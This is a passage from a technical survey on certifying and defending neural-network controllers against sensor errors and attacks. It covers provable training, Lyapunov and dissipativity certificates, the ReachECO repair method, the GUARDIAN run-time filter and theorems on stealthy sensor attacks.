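Regularisation and adversarial training both rely on a search for harmful inputs, which may miss the worst one. Provable training replaces the search with a calculation. For each training example, Wong and colleagues computed limits $\ell$ and $h$ that enclose every output their fuel-injection sensor could give under the permitted errors. If $y$ is the true quantity, the squared error can never exceed

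$$\max\big((\ell-y)^2,\ (h-y)^2\big),$$

and training minimises this number in place of the ordinary squared error.

| Training | Error, correct readings | Error under PGD | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random errors | 6.79% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Provable | 10.78% | 16.40% | 16.51% |
| Provable for large injections only | 6.53% | 34.26% | 35.55% |

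Provable training cut the worst-case error by almost two thirds but made the sensor less accurate when it isn't under attack. The sensor in the last row is a compromise. For injections between 60% and 100% of the maximum, where engineers usually care more about accuracy, it had an error of about 3% with correct readings and a guaranteed error limit of 10.69%, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the ordinary sensor.

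These are averages over 1,000 test examples, so the error in a single estimate can exceed the average limit. In the lowest fifth of the range, even the provably trained sensor had a worst case of 34.52%. Wong and colleagues did not test it in an engine either. In the simple feedback scheme described earlier, a lasting overestimate of 16.5% would leave the engine with 86% of the intended fuel, compared with 69% for an overestimate of 44%.

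Provable training also made the network easier to verify. The quick calculation used in training gave a limit of 50.09% for the ordinary sensor, compared with an exact value of 45.63%. For the provably trained sensor, it gave 16.84%, close to the exact 16.51%.

### Certified training for whole loops

A limit on the network's output does not prove that the loop is stable. Yang and colleagues therefore train the controller together with a Lyapunov function $V$, and with an observer if the sensors do not show the whole state. The conditions are the ones already given for $V$: from every state with $V(x)<\rho$ in a box around the target, $V$ must fall by a fixed share at each step, and no step may lead out of the box. Their method repeats a cycle:

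1. Start from random states in the box and run PGD to find those that violate the conditions most.
2. Add these counterexamples to a growing data set.
3. Retrain the controller, the observer and $V$ to reduce the violations in the data set.
4. Once training is finished, run a verification program to prove the conditions for every state.

The PGD search varies a single state and needs only one step of the loop, so it takes much less computation than an attack on a whole run. It can miss a violation, but this only adds time and doesn't compromise safety, because the final check is done by the verifier, α,β-CROWN. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound for the condition over the box. If the bound is too low to prove the condition, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. Bisection then finds the largest $\rho$ for which the proof succeeds.

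The one-neuron loop $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t-a\tanh x_t$ illustrates one turn of the cycle. The designer wants to certify all states with $|x|\le 2$, using $V=x^2$. With $a=0.3$, the state 2 leads to 2.11, so $V$ rises and 2 is a counterexample. With $a$ raised to 0.42, the state 2 leads to 1.995 instead. $V$ now falls everywhere in the interval except at the target, $x=0$, because $0.42\tanh x$ is larger than $0.2x$ for $0<x\le 2$ and the loop is symmetric about 0.

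Training alone could satisfy the conditions by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states that the region should contain and add a penalty of $V/\rho-1$ for each one still outside. Their conditions are also weaker than those of earlier methods, which required $V$ to decrease throughout the box, even in parts that would never belong to the region. For a simulated quadrotor that does not measure its whole state, PGD kept finding counterexamples during training under the old requirement, but soon found none under the new one.

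Their method handled problems with up to eight variables, including the observer's errors, while the earlier methods they discuss stopped at two to four. They leave camera images to future work. A more basic limitation for defence is that the proof assumes the measurements are correct and only the starting state is uncertain. In the earlier example plant, $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, the controller $u=-0.3x$ multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, and $u=-2.1x$ multiplies it by $-0.9$. The function $V=x^2$ falls by 19% per step in both loops, so they have the same certificate. But false readings can push the first loop at most $3\varepsilon$ from rest and the second $21\varepsilon$.

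### Dissipativity

To cover disturbances as well, the certificate needs an account of what enters the loop from outside. A loop is dissipative if there is a storage function $V$, which is zero at the target and never negative, such that

$$V(x_K)-V(x_0)\le\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}s(d_k,e_k)$$

for every run. Here $d$ is the disturbance, $e$ is the quantity that should stay small, and $s$ is the supply rate. If $V$ is thought of as stored energy, the inequality says that the store can grow by no more than the outside supplies. With $s=0$, the energy can never rise, as in the Lyapunov approach. With $s=\gamma^2|d|^2-|e|^2$, rearranging gives

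$$\sum|e_k|^2\le\gamma^2\sum|d_k|^2+V(x_0),$$

so a loop that starts at its target amplifies disturbances by at most $\gamma$, measured over the whole run.

For example, let $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+d_t$ and $e=x$. With $V=10x^2$ and $\gamma=10$, the supply in one step exceeds the increase in $V$ by $0.9(x-10d)^2$, which is never negative, so the loop is dissipative. No smaller $\gamma$ works, because a constant $d$ drives the state towards $x=10d$, where the supply equals the increase in $V$.

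*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses a cycle of counterexamples, training and verification to certify this property. It also requires the state to stay in the certified region under every permitted disturbance. It uses PGD to search for violations over both states and disturbances, because random samples can miss the thin regions where a condition fails. When the search finds no violation for several rounds, the method simulates runs that start further out and enlarges the training box to include those that return.

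The test used a simulated pendulum with a motor limit of 0.75 N m, just enough to hold the pendulum at any angle, and an outside torque of up to a tenth of that limit. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Compared with the baseline | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 1 | about 2 seconds |
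| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 51.2 times | 9 minutes |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 67.5 times | 36 minutes |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 78.1 times | 32 minutes |

Most of the 78-fold gain therefore comes from a better verifier, and training contributes a factor of 1.52. The baseline solves linear matrix inequalities, a type of condition that computers can check very quickly, but it has to replace each nonlinearity with a range between two straight lines. For instance, if the controller can command up to three times the torque limit, the motor delivers between a third and all of the commanded torque. The proof must then also hold for a motor that delivers only a third of the commanded torque even when the command is small, although the real motor delivers small commands in full. With so little torque near upright, the pendulum might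 fall, so the baseline can certify only a region where large commands never occur. α,β-CROWN works with the actual sine and torque limit.

The factor also depends on the problem. In a second experiment, in which the torque could differ from the command by up to 25%, the area grew by a factor of 10.2, from 0.80 to 8.1. These areas can overstate what is proved for an actual run, because they include every pendulum state that the proof covers for at least one setting of the controller's two internal variables, and a run may start with a different setting.

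The certified bound on amplification is weak. With $\gamma=100$ and an outside torque that stays at its limit of 0.075 N m, the inequality allows a typical deviation of 7.5, in radians and radians per second combined, which is large enough for the pendulum to fall. The proof that the state never leaves the region is probably more useful in practice.

Neither experiment includes false readings, though a proof about outside torques can sometimes cover them. If a controller without memory changed its torque by at most 5 N m per radian, an angle error of 0.015 radians would change the torque by at most 0.075 N m, which would affect the pendulum in the same way as a permitted disturbance. The controller of Junnarkar and colleagues has memory, so a false reading would also change its internal variables, and an analyst would have to extend the proof.

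### Repair after training

Retraining a controller that fails verification may remove the fault but introduce a new one elsewhere. ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, changes the controller only where the proof fails. It requires a controller that divides the state space into cells and uses one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks that compile into digital circuits of this kind, so the repair is a small additional circuit that corrects the action in certain cells.

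The last action before a violation may not be the mistake that caused it. Suppose that at each step a car can reduce its speed by at most 2 m per step, and then moves forward at its new speed. It is 11 m from an obstacle, travels at 6 m per step and does not brake. One step later it is 5 m away, and if it still does not brake, it crashes. Braking fully at 5 m only delays the crash by one step, because the car ends up 1 m from the obstacle at 4 m per step and can slow only to 2. To avoid the crash, the car has to start braking at 11 m, where full braking stops it with 5 m to spare.

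To find such corrections, ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step until some lead to a violation, and then looks for another action. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for two safe actions in a row, then three, and so on. It records states from which no action can prevent a later violation and treats them as unsafe from then on. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller.

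Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe for the verified time, and that the procedure always ends. ReachECO also finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, provided the reachable-set calculation is precise enough to confirm that repair and the solver does not time out.

ReachECO repaired five neural network controllers trained for a cruise-control task. The starting states covered 96% of those in which the car was approaching the one in front and could still avoid a crash. Given only the definition of a crash and full braking as the alternative action, ReachECO made all five controllers provably safe for unlimited time, in 19 seconds on average. It changed 12.6% of the cells. Given the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, it needed 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. A baseline that used the same information but retrained the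 network on the failures also produced provably safe controllers, but it altered 96.9% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining without this information produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run. The average reward of the repaired controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

ReachECO certified three spacecraft docking controllers from their starting region until they had docked. That region was larger than the one in the 2025 verification competition, which no entry could certify in full. One controller needed no change, one needed changes in 5 cells, and one needed changes in 3,309, which is less than 0.001% of its cells. This does not solve the competition's problem, which concerns an ordinary network, because a controller with one action per cell is easier to analyse. In a steering task, the original controller had passed 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible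 collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. Simulated runs hardly ever visited some of these cells, so the danger there may have been real but rare, or only a product of the widened ranges.

Longer searches take a lot of computation. In the cruise-control task, some corrections had to be made at least 11 steps ahead, so searching over several alternative actions was too slow and full braking was the only option. All three tasks have only a few state variables.

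Kresse and colleagues also assume that the controller reads the correct state, and small local repairs may be especially sensitive to errors in that reading. In the braking example, suppose the original controller brakes at 5 m and the repair adds braking at 11 m but not at 12 m, since a car at 12 m can wait one more step. If the sensor reports 12 m when the true distance is 11 m, the controller does not brake and the crash becomes unavoidable. To rule this out, the analysis would have to consider the controller's action in every cell within $\varepsilon$ of the true state.

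### Filtering at run time

A safety filter leaves the controller unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the plant. Most filters treat the estimated state as correct. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents one that accounts for every state the plant might actually be in.

Part of the work happens in advance. Let $c(x)$ be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the edge of a runway. The program works backwards in time with

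$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big),$$

where the control $u$ tries to keep the plant safe and the disturbance $d$ does its worst. In the limit, $V(x)\ge0$ means that some control can keep the plant safe from $x$ indefinitely. Control engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

While the system runs, a network estimates the state from a camera image that an attacker may have changed by up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. A verification program computes all the estimates that the network could have given for the unaltered image. Widening this range by the network's ordinary error gives a set $S$ that contains the true state. The filter then evaluates

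$$\Phi(S,u)=\min_{x\in S,\ d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

If $\Phi$ is not negative for the planned command, the command is safe for every state in $S$, and the filter lets it through. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the command that has the highest $\Phi$.

Rober and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe under two assumptions. Near the edge of the safe set, one direction of control must help in all the states under consideration, and $S$ must be small enough for this to apply. For example, if an aircraft could be at either edge of the runway, no steering command would be safe in both positions. Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the size of $S$ depends on the image, so the guarantee can stop applying during a run. The proof covers only plants with a single control input.

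They tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using 8-by-16-pixel images. A PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, even though $S$ briefly extended beyond the edge. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available. They also sampled 100,000 possible paths, none of which left the runway. All of these paths had to fit the state ranges from one attacked run, so they support the proof for that run but are not 100,000 different attacks.

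In another test, a vehicle located itself by its distance from four landmarks. A filter that treated the estimated state as correct failed in some runs, while GUARDIAN kept the vehicle safe in every simulated run. With GUARDIAN, the vehicle swerved further from the planned path where the arrangement of the landmarks made the position estimate more sensitive to false distances.

The extra caution reduces performance even without an attack. Rober and colleagues show this only in plots, but its size follows from the equations of their one-variable example. The state must stay between −1 and 1, and the sensor is much less precise near −1. If the sensor reading may be off by 0.1, an estimate of −0.6 is compatible with a true state of −1, so the filter does not let the estimate go lower. A plant that should move to −0.95 then stops 0.35 short. If the reading may be off by 0.2, it stops 0.71 short.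 At the upper edge, where the sensor is precise, it can reach 0.95.

Other filters that allow for measurement errors, but were not designed to withstand attacks, did worse in this example. One assumed the same maximum error everywhere and was equally cautious at both edges, another adapted its caution but broke the lower limit, and a third was more cautious than GUARDIAN even with the same ranges for the state.

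The advance calculation usually stores $V$ on a grid, which limits how many state variables the plant can have. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values and six need a trillion. The filter must also be given $\varepsilon$. If the attacker changes the image by more than $\varepsilon$, the true state may lie outside $S$, and the proof no longer holds.

### The limits of anomaly detection

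An attacker who can replace the readings entirely is not bound by any limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. Large changes should be easier to notice, so many systems compare incoming readings with expected ones and switch to a recovery mode when the two disagree. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, investigate when this defence can fail.

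An attack counts as stealthy if, for every possible detector and at every time, the probability of an alarm during the attack exceeds the probability of a false alarm by at most a chosen margin $p$. For example, if $p$ is 5%, a detector with a 1% probability of a false alarm catches the attack with a probability of at most 6%. With a margin of zero, no detector would do better than a random guess.

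Their main theorem states that an attack can drive the plant as far as a chosen distance from its target while remaining stealthy in this sense, if the following conditions hold:

- The attacker knows the plant's equations and can falsify the camera images and all other readings that reach the controller and the detector.
- Without control, the plant is unstable and can move arbitrarily far from its target.
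- With control and without an attack, the loop converges exponentially to its target, fast enough to outweigh the nonlinearity of the plant and the controller.
- The attacker's own estimate of the true state is accurate enough.

The result is probabilistic because the state and the sensor noise must stay within their usual limits until the plant has reached the chosen distance. If the plant diverges quickly, it reaches that distance sooner, and the probability is higher. Fast convergence of the loop makes the condition on nonlinearity easier to satisfy. The better the attacker's estimate, the smaller the margin can be. A second theorem does not require an estimate, but its conditions become harder to satisfy as the chosen distance grows. For linear plants, the attacker needs no estimate under either theorem.

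The attack drove a simulated pendulum that met the conditions into the unsafe region while a standard detector's signal stayed at its normal level. Detectors can still catch attacks not designed to evade them. Khazraei and colleagues mention a detector that easily detected lines painted on a road to mislead a car.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. The results of Khazraei and colleagues do not establish their suggestion that a larger error in the perception network makes a loop more resilient. For a linear plant, a larger error weakens their guarantee that the attack stays hidden, but this does not mean that a detector would find the attack.

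They expect a plant that is stable without control to be safer, but leave the formal analysis open. A simple case supports them. If $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$ and the actuator can supply at most 0.3 in either direction, a plant that starts at rest never gets further than 3 from its target, whatever the controller does. Whether 3 is safe depends on the plant, but the limit holds without any detector. If 0.9 is replaced with 1.2, there is no such limit, and once the state is more than 1.5 from the target, even full correction cannot bring it back.

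For an unstable plant, the theorem implies that protection against small sensor errors conflicts with protection against undetected attacks that use large ones. In the earlier loop, raising the gain $k$ from 0.3 to 0.9 speeds up convergence and reduces the harm from small errors. But faster convergence also makes the conditions for an undetected attack with large errors easier to satisfy. A designer can avoid this conflict by adding a sensor that the attacker cannot falsify, as long as its readings show when the plant is moving away from its target.
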